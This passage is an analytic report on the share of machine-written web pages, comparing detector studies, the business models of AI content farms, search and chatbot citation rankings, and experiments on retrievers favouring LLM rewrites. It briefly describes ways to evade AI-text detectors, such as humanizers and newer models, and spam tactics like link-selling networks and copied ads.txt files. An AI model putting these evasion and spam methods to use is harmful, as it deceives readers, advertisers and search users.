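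Visokay and colleagues estimate that the machine-written share is 32.8 percent for English-only pages, 20.2 percent for pages that combine English with another language, and 17.0 percent for pages with no English. The gap between English-only pages and pages with no English grew from less than one percentage point in February 2023 to almost 16 in August 2026.

The machine-written share is 30 percent among pages with at least 300 words and 15 percent among those with fewer than 150. Because longer pages contribute more tokens to a corpus, the machine-written share of the text could exceed the share of pages. The comparison between lengths is uncertain, however, because the statistical model used the same detector sensitivity for every length, while detectors usually miss more short texts. A page also counts as fully machine-written even if a language model edited only part of it.

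### Why two studies with the same detector disagree

Pew's estimate of 10 percent and Visokay and colleagues' estimate of 32.8 percent for English-only pages both rely on Common Crawl and Open Pangram, and their snapshots are a month apart. They differ most in which pages were eligible. Pew kept pages with less than 500 characters of main text, such as login screens and menus, while Visokay and colleagues excluded them, which removed 42 percent of all captures. If none of the excluded pages contained machine-written text, and English pages were excluded at the average rate, including the short pages would lower the 32.8 percent estimate to about 19 percent.

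Visokay and colleagues estimate that Open Pangram would flag 13 to 19 percent of all English captures if they skipped the text extraction. They write that this range brackets Pew's result, but Pew's 10 percent is below the range. Eligibility therefore explains most, but not all, of the gap.

Part of the remainder probably comes from the cut-off for flagging a page. Open Pangram scores each text from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI-generated). Pew Research Center flagged pages that scored at least 0.2, a cut-off it chose to match Pangram's commercial detector. Visokay and colleagues chose one that would flag 1 percent of the human texts in a benchmark, a test set of texts whose origin is known. Their cut-off flagged 4.5 percent of real English pages from before 2022, or about 3 percent when each centrality tier is weighted by its number of pages. Pew's cut-off flagged about 1 percent of early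 pages, which suggests that it was stricter.

A stricter cut-off also excludes more of the text that AI only lightly edited. Both studies count AI editing, but Pew looked for "meaningful" signs of it. Pew also ran the detector on all the text in the body of the page, including menus and footers, which can dilute the signal from a machine-written passage.

Weighting explains little of the difference between the two estimates. Pew sampled pages at random and counted each one equally. Visokay and colleagues oversampled central domains but then weighted the results by the number of pages in each group. The definition of an English page could matter more. If Pew's sample included bilingual pages, the comparable figure from Visokay and colleagues would be about 28 percent instead of 32.8 percent, before any adjustment for eligibility.

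Error correction is the last difference. If a detector's sensitivity and specificity are known, the share it flags can be converted into an estimate of the true share:

true share = (flagged + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The numerator subtracts false flags and the denominator adjusts for missed texts. With a specificity of 0.99 and a sensitivity of 0.72, the rate Open Pangram achieved on generated English text in the RAID benchmark, Pew's 10 percent becomes 0.09 ÷ 0.71, or 12.7 percent. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it becomes 18 percent. Pew didn't make this correction, so its figure is probably somewhat low even for the pages it covers.

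However, correcting for missed texts probably added little to Visokay and colleagues' English estimate. Their fitted values imply that Open Pangram's sensitivity on recent English pages was at least about 93 percent, far above its result on RAID. If sensitivity were instead 72 percent, the same flags would imply that more than 40 percent of English-only pages contain machine-written text.

The higher figure is more relevant to training data because developers extract the main text from web pages, and what remains is closer to the pages that Visokay and colleagues counted. Pew's figure better describes what someone would find by opening a random English-language web address.

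### How a level flow raises the stock

A steady share of AI among new articles does not mean that the web's composition has settled. Let S be the machine-written share of the stock and f the share of the flow. Let r be the fraction of next year's pages that are new. If the pages that disappear are as often machine-written as those that stay, next year's stock is (1 − r)S + rf, so

yearly change = r(f − S)

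With r = 0.3, f = 0.35 and S = 0.10, the machine-written share of the stock rises by 0.3 × 0.25, or 7.5 percentage points, in the first year, to 17.5 percent. It rises by about 5 points in the second year and by less than 4 in the third. Growth keeps slowing as the share levels off at 35 percent, the machine-written share of the flow.

Nobody has measured the turnover rate r directly, and the studies imply different values. Visokay and colleagues found that the machine-written share of the stock grew by 8.1 points a year over a period when it averaged about 17 percent. That growth implies an r of about 0.25 if half of all new pages were machine-written, as among Graphite's articles, or about 0.45 if 35 percent were. Pew's figures imply slower turnover. Its machine-written share for .com pages rose by 3.9 points between early 2025 and early 2026, which implies an r of about 0.14 if 35 percent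 of new pages were machine-written.

The equation also implies that growth would slow if the flow were level. Visokay and colleagues found that growth nearly doubled after January 2025, so Graphite's plateau cannot fully explain the trend. The flow was still climbing in 2023 and 2024, which explains part of the increase. The flow may also have kept rising outside English articles. On bilingual pages, for instance, growth went from 2.7 to 9.2 points a year.

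Site owners can also add machine-written text to existing pages, which the equation ignores. In a study of 34,172 sites with pages dated both before and after ChatGPT's launch, He and Govindan found that the later pages had clearly more machine-like scores on 14 percent of sites. When they shuffled the dates at random, only about 1 percent of sites met the same test.

### What the detectors miss

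The Binoculars detector measures how improbable a text is under one language model, then divides this by how improbable a second model's predictions are under the first. A low ratio suggests machine-written text. The method needs no examples from new models, which made it attractive for large studies, but it is no longer among the best detectors.

In September 2026 the website builder Wix overhauled its AI system. The Binoculars-based classifier used by He and Govindan missed all 67 sites they generated with the new version, compared with about 2 percent of sites from the older version. They also generated a small sample of seven sites with each of nine models released in 2026. The classifier missed every site written by Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5.5 and the three OpenAI models (GPT-5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol), and most of those written by Claude Sonnet 5.5. It did better on MiniMax M2.5,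 GLM-5 and DeepSeek V3.2.

Pangram's commercial detector identified all the new Wix sites and correctly classified 660 Wix blog posts and 660 pages from 2014. He and Govindan estimate that checking 100,000 sites with Pangram would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 with Binoculars, so they kept Binoculars and treated their results as lower bounds. The share of machine-dominated sites in their data peaked at 25.0 percent for sites first archived in the first half of 2025 and was lower afterwards. The decline may only mean that site owners switched to models whose text Binoculars cannot detect.

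The same weakness affects the estimate of 24 percent. Binoculars flagged only 8 to 13 percent of the recent pages that Open Pangram flagged, and Visokay and colleagues describe Binoculars as close to uninformative in their model. Although they used two detectors, their result therefore depends almost entirely on Open Pangram. Pew also used Pangram detectors, as did Dolezal and colleagues, so agreement between these studies is weaker evidence than it seems. The commercial Pangram 4 misses many of the same texts as Open Pangram. In tests on the RAID benchmark, it missed 36 percent of the texts that Open Pangram had missed, but only 4 percent of those that Open Pangram had caught.

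Even detectors from the same company often disagree about which pages to flag as machine-written. Pew Research Center ran 62,370 pages through both Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 3.3 and found 96 percent agreement, mostly on pages that neither detector flagged. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.61. If both detectors flagged pages equally often, these figures imply that only about 63 percent of the pages flagged by one were also flagged by the other. Their totals can still be close because disagreements in opposite directions cancel out.

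Graphite provides the best check of Pangram's results against other companies' detectors. GPTZero and Copyleaks showed the same rise and plateau as Pangram. All three wrongly flagged less than 2 percent of articles from before ChatGPT as AI-written. They also missed less than 2 percent, on average, of 6,000 test articles from GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. But Graphite generated those test articles from summaries with a standard prompt and did not test AI-written articles that people had edited.

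Word counts provide some evidence of machine-written text without relying on a detector. On dated pages published after ChatGPT's launch, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes had about doubled in frequency since 2023, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. People can also pick up these habits, so the counts support the upward trend but cannot establish what percentage of the web is machine-written.

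Any estimate of the machine-written share depends on how it counts text written partly by a person and partly by a model. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) notes that a writer may use AI only for an outline, a draft or a final edit. On a benchmark of texts that people wrote with a model, Open Pangram flagged 94 percent and Binoculars 34 percent. Yet Pangram labelled only 1.9 percent of Graphite's articles as containing AI-assisted text. Either AI-assisted articles are rarer than many people think, or Pangram tends to classify them as fully human or fully AI-generated.

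Some publishers may also try to avoid search penalties by using a "humanizer", a tool that rewrites machine text to evade detection. In tests on academic writing, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that most of Pangram's high scores disappeared after a humanizer rewrote the text. No study has measured how many publishers use these tools.

The figures for languages other than English are the least certain. Open Pangram caught only 36 percent of machine-written texts in a non-English benchmark, while Pangram 4 caught 71 percent. More than half of the non-English pages in the sample were in languages that the validation data did not cover. The estimate for pages with no English ranges from 13 to 18 percent under different reasonable assumptions. It is also unclear how to count AI translations. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) notes that the developers of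 Pangram 4.1 list AI translations as outside the detector's scope.

Any correction for missed texts depends on the detector's sensitivity, the share of machine-written pages it catches, which can't be determined from the share of pages flagged. Suppose a detector flags 20 percent of all pages and wrongly flags 3 percent of human-written ones. If its sensitivity is 90 percent, the true share of machine-written pages is 19.5 percent. If newer models have reduced its sensitivity to 60 percent, the true share is almost 30 percent.

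Visokay and colleagues could measure false flags on pages from before 2022, when almost everything online was human-written. They had no comparable set of recent pages known to be machine-written, so their model relies on prior assumptions to separate a drop in detector sensitivity from a change in the true share. They assumed that detector accuracy shifted once, after 2021, and then stayed the same. Variations on this assumption put the machine-written share for August 2026 at 22.3 to 24.2 percent. Allowing no shift gave 27.7 percent but fitted the data much worse. In a small pilot that let specificity change continuously, the estimate fell to between 9 and 22 percent, because the model attributed part of the recent rise in flags to more false alarms. The published interval of 22.9 to 24.4 percent does not include this uncertainty. Reducing the uncertainty would take a large sample of current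 web pages whose authors are known.

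## Who runs machine-written sites, how they earn and where they rank

Websites contain some clues to why their owners publish machine-written pages, such as advertising code, shop links and the account numbers that advertising networks use to identify whom to pay. The researchers He and Govindan looked for these clues on 10,070 machine-dominated sites, whose prose comes mostly from language models, and on 13,851 other sites chosen at random. Both groups include sites from Common Crawl and from Bing's search results. The researchers checked up to three live pages per site and had a language model sort the sites by purpose.

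### Small businesses and publishers

In the Common Crawl sample, 79.6 percent of machine-dominated sites had a clear financial incentive to attract visitors, compared with 59.9 percent of other sites. A site met this test if it carried advertisements or affiliate links, or had a commercial purpose. The test therefore includes businesses that earn nothing from page views, such as a plumber with a website.

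The breakdown by type, calculated here from He and Govindan's counts for both samples together, shows how many of these sites are ordinary businesses:

| Type of site | Share of machine-dominated sites | Share of other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Service businesses | 35.5% | 29.0% |
| Publishers of articles and guides | 29.1% | 23.0% |
| Online shops | 14.2% | 9.7% |
| Affiliate sites | 9.8% | 6.4% |
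| Online software companies | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| Personal sites and organisations | 2.3% | 20.3% |
| Other | 5.7% | 8.4% |

The widest gap, 18 percentage points, is in personal sites and those of organisations such as clubs. It is nearly as large as the gap in financial incentives, so the 79.6 percent is probably due more to the rarity of personal sites than to a surplus of content farms. He and Govindan suggest that people who run such sites either don't want to risk their reputation or have no reason to publish in bulk.

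Service businesses, shops and software companies make up 53 percent of the machine-dominated sites. Many are heating and plumbing contractors, restoration firms or behavioural health clinics whose sites offer little more than contact details and an appointment form. Search traffic can be worth far more to them than to a content farm. If one visitor in a thousand books a job that leaves a plumber $300 in profit, the page earns $300 per thousand views, about 25 times what Demand Media took in from the same number. This income would not change if an advertising network stopped paying for machine-written pages.

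Publishers and affiliate sites are closer to typical content farms, but many of the publishers have no visible income. He and Govindan found no advertisements or affiliate links on 1,506 of the 2,933 machine-dominated publishers. Some of these looked like hobby projects, new sites or abandoned ones, with articles on bird care, crystals or board-game rules. The other publishers and the affiliate sites together make up about 24 percent of all machine-dominated sites.

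That figure may be too low. Some advertisements load only after a visitor accepts cookies or logs in, and some owners earn money in ways that aren't visible on the page. For example, stongle.com, a gemstone blog listed as having no clear income, belongs to a group of 32 sites (described below) that appear to sell links.

### Advertising without regular readers

Among sites that carry advertising, machine-dominated ones more often use networks that are easy to join. Google's AdSense appeared on 16.9 percent of machine-dominated sites and 12.1 percent of the others, and Ezoic, another entry-level service, on 2.4 and 0.9 percent. Machine-dominated sites less often use Raptive, Mediavine, PubMatic and Sovrn, which accept only higher-quality sites or have buyers bid against each other to raise the price. At least one of these four appeared on 3.7 percent of machine-dominated sites and 6.3 percent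 of the others. Among publishers alone, the figures were 9.0 and 14.7 percent. It is unclear whether the selective networks rejected machine-written sites or the sites had too few visitors to apply.

Few of these owners try to bring readers back. Only 3.1 percent of machine-dominated sites had links for subscriptions or donations, compared with 8.6 percent of other sites, and 2.3 percent used newsletter tools such as Mailchimp and Substack, compared with 7.1 percent. Both gaps are almost as wide among sites of the same type. He and Govindan conclude that machine-dominated sites mostly earn from one-off visits. This fits the earlier argument about reputation, because an owner without regular readers has less future income to lose.

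### Owners with many sites

A site's AdSense ID identifies the account that Google pays, so two sites with the same ID share a payee. Affiliate tags work similarly. Of the 2,093 sites with an AdSense ID or affiliate tag, 256 shared one with another site in the sample, and 171 of those were machine-dominated. Among machine-dominated sites, 17.3 percent shared an AdSense ID, compared with 8.8 percent of other sites. The true rates must be higher, because He and Govindan could detect a shared ID only if at least two of an owner's sites were in their sample. About a quarter of the groups with a shared ID or tag also included sites that were not machine-dominated, so some owners use language models for only part of their business.

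The largest group has 18 sites that share one AdSense ID and cover recipes, homes and lifestyle. Each site focuses on one narrow keyword, such as eggs, and credits every article to a single invented author with an AI-generated portrait. The sites have between 8,358 and 26,316 posts each and more than 290,000 in total. At its 2010 rate, Demand Media would have needed about 51 days to produce that many with its 10,000 freelancers. Writers' fees of $5 to $15 per article would have cost it between $1.5 million and $4.4 million, compared with $2,900 for AI-generated drafts at one cent each.

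A count of sites understates how much text such owners produce and how much they could add to a training corpus. If the other machine-dominated sites averaged 100 pages each, these 18 would hold about 22 percent of all the pages. But Common Crawl limits how many pages it takes from each domain, so most of the 290,000 posts are probably missing from any single crawl.

He and Govindan also grouped sites that run on identical software. This is weaker evidence of a common owner, since two contractors may have hired the same web designer. They found 270 such groups containing 1,094 machine-dominated sites, but the sites in only 36 groups also shared an ID, an email address or a custom footer.

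In one group of 32 sites, the match was much more specific. The sites look alike and send the same three database queries, which He and Govindan treat as proof of shared source code. They publish general articles on topics such as lifestyle, jewellery or science and carry no advertisements or affiliate links. All 32 link to sites in SAPE, a Russian network whose customers pay for links to rise in search results.

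A link seller doesn't need readers, because the articles only have to make its site look real enough for a search engine to count the links. These links could also lead Common Crawl to collect more of the customers' pages, though nobody seems to have measured this.

### Revived domains and faster publishing

Many machine-dominated sites have addresses older than ChatGPT. Of the 2,470 that He and Govindan found through Bing, 1,669 had at least one page in the Internet Archive from before 2023.

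A third of these older addresses seem to have been out of use. For 326 of them, the archive held fewer than five pages from before ChatGPT, and the domain looked unused or parked. Another 229 had once been active but had no archived pages from 2020 to 2022. Only about 6 percent of the sites that were not machine-dominated fit either description. CGS.org belonged to the non-profit Center for Governmental Studies in 1997 and later hosted blog posts on topics from the weather to tattoos. HackySackGame.com went from a parked page to advice on injuries. Other sites may still link to an old domain, which would give a new owner an early advantage in rankings based on links. The study did not test whether people bought the domains for that reason.

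Most of the remaining two-thirds changed from human to machine writing while in use. For 883 of them, He and Govindan had archived pages from before and after ChatGPT's launch. Binoculars flagged 5.4 percent of the earlier pages and 65.3 percent of the later ones. On RAMIndustries.com, every car-maintenance guide from the later period began with a stray marker of the kind chatbots put before web code. Another site, employeebenefitscenter.net, kept the same author name and topics, but its posts became more formulaic and their median length fell from 474 words to 373.

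Sites that switched also seem to have published faster. Among sites that gained at least five archived pages every year from 2020 to 2022, the median machine-dominated site had 2.3 times as many newly captured pages after ChatGPT's release as before. The median for other sites was 0.7 times as many. Captures depend on how often the Internet Archive visits a site as well as how much its owner publishes, so the comparison between the two groups is more reliable than either number alone.

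A few sites that switch to machine writing can considerably raise the machine-written share of new pages. Suppose ten sites publish equally often and one switches. If that site then publishes 2.3 times as much as before and the others 0.7 times as much, it produces about 27 percent of the new pages. Someone who counted sites and assumed equal output would estimate its share at 10 percent.

### Rankings on Bing

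To see which sites people find when they search, He and Govindan ran 10,000 Bing queries between February and August 2025, using the titles of random how-to articles from wikiHow. At least one machine-dominated site appeared in the top ten results for 43.8 percent of the queries, and in the top twenty for 63.5 percent.

These percentages are high partly because a query counts if any of its ten or twenty results leads to such a site. The 2,470 machine-dominated sites averaged 6.1 links each, for a total of about 15,000 of at most 200,000 results, or 7.5 percent. The true share is probably higher, because the researchers could classify only the 18,169 sites with enough suitable pages, out of 59,046 in Bing's results. Of the classified sites, 13.6 percent were machine-dominated.

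Machine-dominated sites ranked almost as high as the others. Their median rank was 12.0, compared with 11.0 for the others, and their average rank was 11.7, compared with 11.2. They also appeared about as often, with 6.1 links per site compared with 6.0. He and Govindan infer that Bing does not significantly lower the rank of such sites.

That inference holds only for sites in the top twenty. If Bing had demoted a content farm to fiftieth place, the site would be missing from the sample, and the average rank of the remaining machine-dominated sites would not change. How-to questions also favour machine writing, because many have answers that have been online for decades. The results might differ for news or product reviews.

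In this sample, machine-dominated sites and other sites had a clear financial incentive about equally often, unlike in Common Crawl. Perhaps how-to searches mostly lead to commercial sites anyway, or perhaps commercial sites rank equally well whether or not they use AI.

### Rankings on Google

AI-generated articles are at a clearer disadvantage in Google's results. Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?* covers the first two pages of results for 31,493 search terms in June 2025. The firm kept only English articles and lists, and classified each as AI-generated if the Surfer detector attributed more than half of its text to AI. By this measure, 14 percent of all the articles were AI-generated, compared with 7 percent of those in first place. The share was below average in the top three positions and above average after the tenth.

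Surfer's errors make the difference look smaller than it is. In Graphite's tests, the detector missed 0.6 percent of AI articles and wrongly flagged 4.2 percent of human-written ones. Correcting for both errors lowers the AI share from 14 percent to about 10 percent overall, and from 7 percent to about 3 percent in first place. AI articles would then be less than a third as common in first place as in the results as a whole.

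Graphite also picked one AI article and one human article at random for each search term that had both. The human article tended to rank higher, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Because each pair came from the same search term, the result can't be explained by AI articles clustering around certain terms, but differences between the sites or in the articles' ages could still explain it. An older human article, for example, may have ranked higher because it had more time to collect links and clicks. Graphite warns that many hidden factors affect rankings and that isolating one of them is difficult.

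The findings for Google and Bing can be reconciled, because a large shortfall of machine-written pages at the very top, where most people click, can have little effect on an average over twenty positions. Suppose these pages appear half as often as expected in first place, 70 percent as often in second, 80 percent as often in third, and at the expected rate in positions four to twenty. Their average rank would then be only about half a place lower than that of other pages, which is the difference found on Bing.

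The share also depends on the subject. Counting articles that Surfer rated as more than 90 percent AI, Graphite found the lowest shares in food (4.5 percent), news (4.7) and travel (6.5), and the highest in productivity (14.1) and cryptocurrency (13.3). The food and travel figures may be low because recipes and travel reports are better when the writer has cooked the dish or visited the place. Another possible reason is that these subjects have many long-established sites.

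Graphite published this audit in October 2025, and it is still the newest edition. An earlier edition from May 2024 found 12 percent with a different detector, so the rise to 14 percent may not be real. Graphite's May 2026 study updated only the AI share of newly published articles and cited the 2025 audit for search results. The roughly 50 percent in that study is not directly comparable with the 14 percent in Google's results, because search results include many articles from before ChatGPT. Their AI share should therefore be lower even if Google treats new human and AI articles alike.

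Graphite suggests that the AI share of new articles levelled off because publishers found that AI-written articles rank poorly. This is reasonable, but the firm has no data on publishers' decisions. The break-even example in the first section also showed that poor average rankings need not deter a publisher whose drafts cost one cent each.

A good ranking is weak evidence that search led someone to publish a page. Bing may rank a page well even if a business wrote it for existing customers. To find out whether rankings change what people write, researchers would need to compare what affected sites and similar unaffected sites published before and after a change in the ranking rules. Shared AdSense accounts, paid links and revived domains are better evidence of an owner's motives than rank is, because the owner has to set them up deliberately.

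### Pages that chatbots cite

Some publishers now write pages so that chatbots with web search will cite them, which marketers call generative engine optimisation (GEO). Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources?*, mention brands that publish AI-written "best of" lists that rank their own product first.

Researchers asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment through the websites ordinary users see. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, and Pangram classified about 16 percent of those as AI-generated. Copilot had the highest rate at 27.8 percent, followed by Gemini at 14.7, Perplexity at 9.4 and ChatGPT at 7.3. ChatGPT's figure is a share of all the pages it cited, including those without readable text. As a share of readable pages only, it would be about 10 percent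 if unreadable pages were as common among ChatGPT's citations as in the whole sample.

The detector, Pangram, may have missed many AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos tested it on 105 recent articles from seven sites that journalists had identified as AI-written, and it failed to flag 31 percent. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23 percent. Some of the 105 articles may have had human authors, though, which would make that estimate too high.

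The 25 domains that the chatbots cited most, which include Wikipedia and several government sites, received 23.8 percent of all citations but supplied only 2.9 percent of the AI-generated pages. The rest came from a large number of little-known sites, most of which supplied just one page each. This matches Common Crawl, where machine-written text is most common on sites that few others link to.

Graphite found a higher share for ChatGPT and Perplexity, with AI-generated articles making up 18 percent of the articles each cited. Its sample included only articles and lists, not pages such as encyclopedia entries or official pages, which probably explains much of the difference. The 18 percent is only slightly above the 14 percent Graphite found for Google, so by this measure chatbots are not much more likely than search to surface AI-written articles.

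Neither audit shows which pages were written for chatbots. The AI-generated sources in Allaham and Diakopoulos's sample include Reddit posts, articles in a government archive of medical papers and pages from a United Nations climate programme, all presumably meant for other readers. Another 28 sources came from factually.co, which describes itself as an AI-powered research tool.

AI shopping advice often cites commercial pages. *86% of AI best-product answers cite a commercial source, GetCited finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports on an analysis of 106,758 citations in which 25.4 percent of the cited pages disclosed affiliate or other paid ties. TechRadar and Forbes Advisor led the list. The analysis comes from a seller of article placements, who has an interest in showing that they work. The figure also does not measure how many of the pages were machine-written, and established publishers such as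 these two were earning affiliate commissions long before ChatGPT.

According to *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026), chance has a large effect on which sources AI answers cite when someone repeats a question, so tailoring a page to chatbots may be unreliable. That gives a company with one carefully written page a reason not to try, but a bulk publisher can respond by putting out more pages, as it can when search rankings are uncertain. The same study found that Google's AI answers were much less likely to cite sites that block Google's AI crawler. If reputable publishers block it more often than content farms do, that leaves more room in those answers for machine-written pages.

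### Advertising on AI content farms

The best recent evidence on how these sites earn money comes from DoubleVerify, a company that checks where advertisers' ads appear. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, October 2026) reports the company's figures. Monthly ad requests from "AI slop" pages, the company's term for low-quality AI-generated content, rose from 184 million in January 2026 to 834 million in September. In the second quarter of 2026, there were more than five times as many such sites as a year earlier, and traffic to them was four times as high.

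By these figures, the average site had at least a fifth fewer visits than the year before, so the number of sites grew faster than the number of readers. The economic models predict such a drop when many publishers enter a market at once.

An ad request is a page's call for an advertisement to fill a space, whether or not anyone buys the space. DoubleVerify sells a tool that keeps advertisements off machine-written sites, so it benefits from concern about them. Part of the increase may also reflect better detection. Flynn and Fischer connect the growth to competition for chatbots' recommendations, but the counts do not separate sites that seek citations from sites that get their visitors in other ways.

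A network that DoubleVerify uncovered shows that a few readers can produce many requests. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe more than 200 sites under common control, which they named AutoBait. The operators left their instructions to the language model in the sites' code. The model had to write each article as a slide show with a set number of slides, each with a headline of four to seven words and a paragraph of 50 to 70 words that would arouse fear, anger, shock or relief. The most sensational slides came first. Typical headlines were about moles, itches and sores.

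Some articles had 56 slides, and each slide could hold eight advertisements, so a reader who clicked through to the end would load at least 448 advertisements. The code also allowed advertisements to refresh every few seconds, which would raise the total. If every AI slop page worked this way, fewer than two million complete readings would account for all 834 million requests in September.

The longest articles have 56 slides and cost about $2.24 to produce, at four cents per slide, which Nagornov and colleagues attribute to the image generator. That is much more than a plain text article costs, but each complete reading shows 448 advertisements. At a hypothetical $1 per thousand advertisements, five complete readings would cover the cost. A 56-slide article also contains more than 3,000 words of alarming text, far more than a typical how-to page, so it would contribute more text to a corpus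 if it passed the filters.

Some sites buy ads to attract readers instead of relying on search engines. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* describes networks that advertise AI-generated companions and send people who click to pages full of advertisements and paid search results. The owner profits if a visitor brings in more than the click cost. DoubleVerify counted over two million visits a month to these networks in early 2026 and estimated that one of them could earn a few hundred thousand dollars a year. Because such a business buys its traffic, losing its advertising account would end it, but a lower search ranking would not affect it.

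Counts of AI content farms vary widely. DeepSee.io, which compiles block lists for advertisers, listed 221,194 AI slop domains in 2026, up from 96,791 a year earlier, according to Digiday. NewsGuard, which rates news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by March 2026, according to Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues. NewsGuard's count is about seventy times smaller because the company concentrates on sites that resemble news outlets. Both counts roughly doubled within a year, and The Decoder reports that NewsGuard's list was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month.

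Well-known companies pay for some of this, usually without knowing it, because software buys most advertising space automatically. Over two months in 2023, NewsGuard found 393 advertisements from 141 major brands on such sites. MediaPost's *Study Finds AI News Sites Proliferating, Underwritten By Blue-Chip Advertisers* reports that Google had served 356 of them. All 393 appeared on 55 of the 217 AI news sites that NewsGuard then knew of, so most such sites had no visible advertising from major brands at the time.

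Some operators also divert money meant for real publishers. Publishers list the companies that may sell their advertising space in a public file called ads.txt. According to Digiday's *‘We’re seeing an immense uplift in the scale’*, AI content farms copy these files to pose as legitimate sellers. Rocky Moss, the head of DeepSee.io, advises companies that buy advertising space through Google's exchange to use only sites that have offered it consistently for more than a year. That would exclude most new content farms, but also any new site written by a person.

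## Experiments on whether ranking models prefer machine-written text

To test whether wording affects rank, researchers give a ranking model a human passage and a machine rewrite with the same meaning, and compare their scores. Observations of Bing and Google cannot isolate the effect of wording, because machine-written pages also tend to differ from other pages in their links, age and subject. Source bias is a consistent tendency to rank either the human passages or the rewrites higher. A bias towards rewrites would give publishers another reason to use language models, besides their low cost.

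### Matching words and matching meanings

Term-based retrieval compares the words in a query with those in a passage. Its best-known formula, BM25, adds points for each query word that appears in the passage. Rare words add more points than common ones, each repetition adds less than the one before, and the formula adjusts for passage length. For the query "remove limescale from kettle", a passage about "descaling" gets no points for "limescale" unless it also uses that word.

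Dense retrieval can match a query to a passage with a similar meaning. A neural network called a retriever turns the query and each passage into vectors, which are lists of several hundred numbers. Texts with similar meanings should have similar vectors. A passage's score is usually the dot product of its vector and the query's, found by multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results.

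A retriever usually starts as a pretrained language model. It then trains on queries, each with one matching passage and several that do not match, and learns to score the match higher. In unsupervised training, software creates the matches, for example by pairing two excerpts from one document. In supervised fine-tuning, the matches come from relevance labels, which are usually people's judgements of which passages answer which queries. The most common source of labels is MS MARCO, a large Microsoft dataset of search queries.

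### The first paired experiments

The paired design comes from Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*. They had Llama 2 rewrite every passage in SciFact (5,183 abstracts of scientific papers) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia passages) without seeing the queries. Ranking models then ranked the human passages and their rewrites in one list. As a check, the researchers and their colleagues compared 100 pairs without knowing which passage was the rewrite, and judged 99 of them equally relevant to the query.

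The experiments measure rankings with NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain). Each relevant passage earns credit that shrinks with its position, from 1 in first place to 0.63 in second and 0.5 in third. NDCG is the total divided by the highest total possible. Dai and colleagues calculated it once for human passages and once for rewrites, each time treating the other source as irrelevant, and then compared the two:

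Relative Δ = (NDCG human − NDCG LLM) ÷ ½(NDCG human + NDCG LLM) × 100%

A positive value means that human passages ranked higher. The scale runs from −200 to +200.

At rank one, all four dense retrievers favoured the rewrites on both datasets, with values from −7.1 to −51.8. Two rerankers, slower models that reorder the top results of an initial search, also favoured the rewrites, and one of them, monoT5, reached −67.3 on SciFact. BM25 favoured human text, at +23.9 and +16.5, but favoured neither at rank one for ChatGPT's rewrites of SciFact.

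Counting only first place makes the bias look large, because a tiny difference in score can decide which passage ranks first. Over the top five places, the dense retrievers' values ranged from −2.4 to −20.5.

The advantage also depends on what competitors do. When Dai and colleagues searched the human passages and the rewrites separately, the retrievers performed about equally well on both. A publisher might therefore gain by having a model reword an article, but the gain would disappear if every rival did the same.

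### How fine-tuning changes the preference

All four of those dense retrievers had trained on MS MARCO. *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026) tested whether that training caused the bias by evaluating four unsupervised retrievers on the same two datasets before and after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, the retrievers favoured human text in four of the eight model-dataset combinations and rewrites in the other four.

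The retriever Contriever shows how much the training data matters. The table gives its Relative Δ for first place. Xion and Nejdl omit the ½ from their printed formula, but their figures match the version above.

| Contriever's training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised only | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| Fine-tuned on MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Fine-tuned on human passages from the same dataset | −16.5 | +96.4 |
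| Fine-tuned on rewrites of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The change on SciFact involves few queries. The published scores imply that before fine-tuning on MS MARCO, a relevant human passage came first for 83 of the 300 test queries and a relevant rewrite for 68. Afterwards the counts were 72 and 93. If each were equally likely to come first, a gap at least as large as the first would occur about one time in four, and one at least as large as the second about one time in eight. The reversal on NQ320K is much stronger evidence because that dataset has 7,830 test queries.

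The last row of the table suggests a possible feedback loop. If developers train retrievers on web text that is increasingly machine-written, the retrievers may come to favour such text more strongly.

Results for the other three retrievers are less clear. After fine-tuning on MS MARCO, seven of the eight combinations favoured rewrites at rank one, but three of the eight had favoured them even more strongly before. Fine-tuning also made some retrievers much worse at finding relevant passages. One put a relevant passage first for 138 of SciFact's 300 queries before fine-tuning and for only 29 afterwards, so its value of −75.9 is weak evidence about working search systems.

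A larger study, *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), supports the general pattern. The researchers tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets from *Cocktail* (2024), a benchmark that pairs human passages with LLM rewrites. They measured each source's share of the top five results, weighted by position, and subtracted the rewrites' share from the human share. A value of −0.1 means rewrites hold 55 percent and human passages 45 percent.

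The five retrievers trained mainly on relevance labels favoured machine-written rewrites in all 70 combinations of model and dataset, with a statistically significant difference in 61. General-purpose models, which are trained on broader mixtures of data, varied widely. GTE favoured rewrites on 13 of the 14 datasets, while BCE favoured human text on 12.

Huang and colleagues also fine-tuned three unsupervised retrievers on MS MARCO, and preference shifted towards rewrites in 34 of 42 combinations. The other eight had all favoured rewrites before fine-tuning, as had the three exceptions in Xion and Nejdl's study. Fine-tuning on MS MARCO therefore seems to move retrievers towards a moderate preference for rewrites, whatever their initial preference.

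### Predictable text

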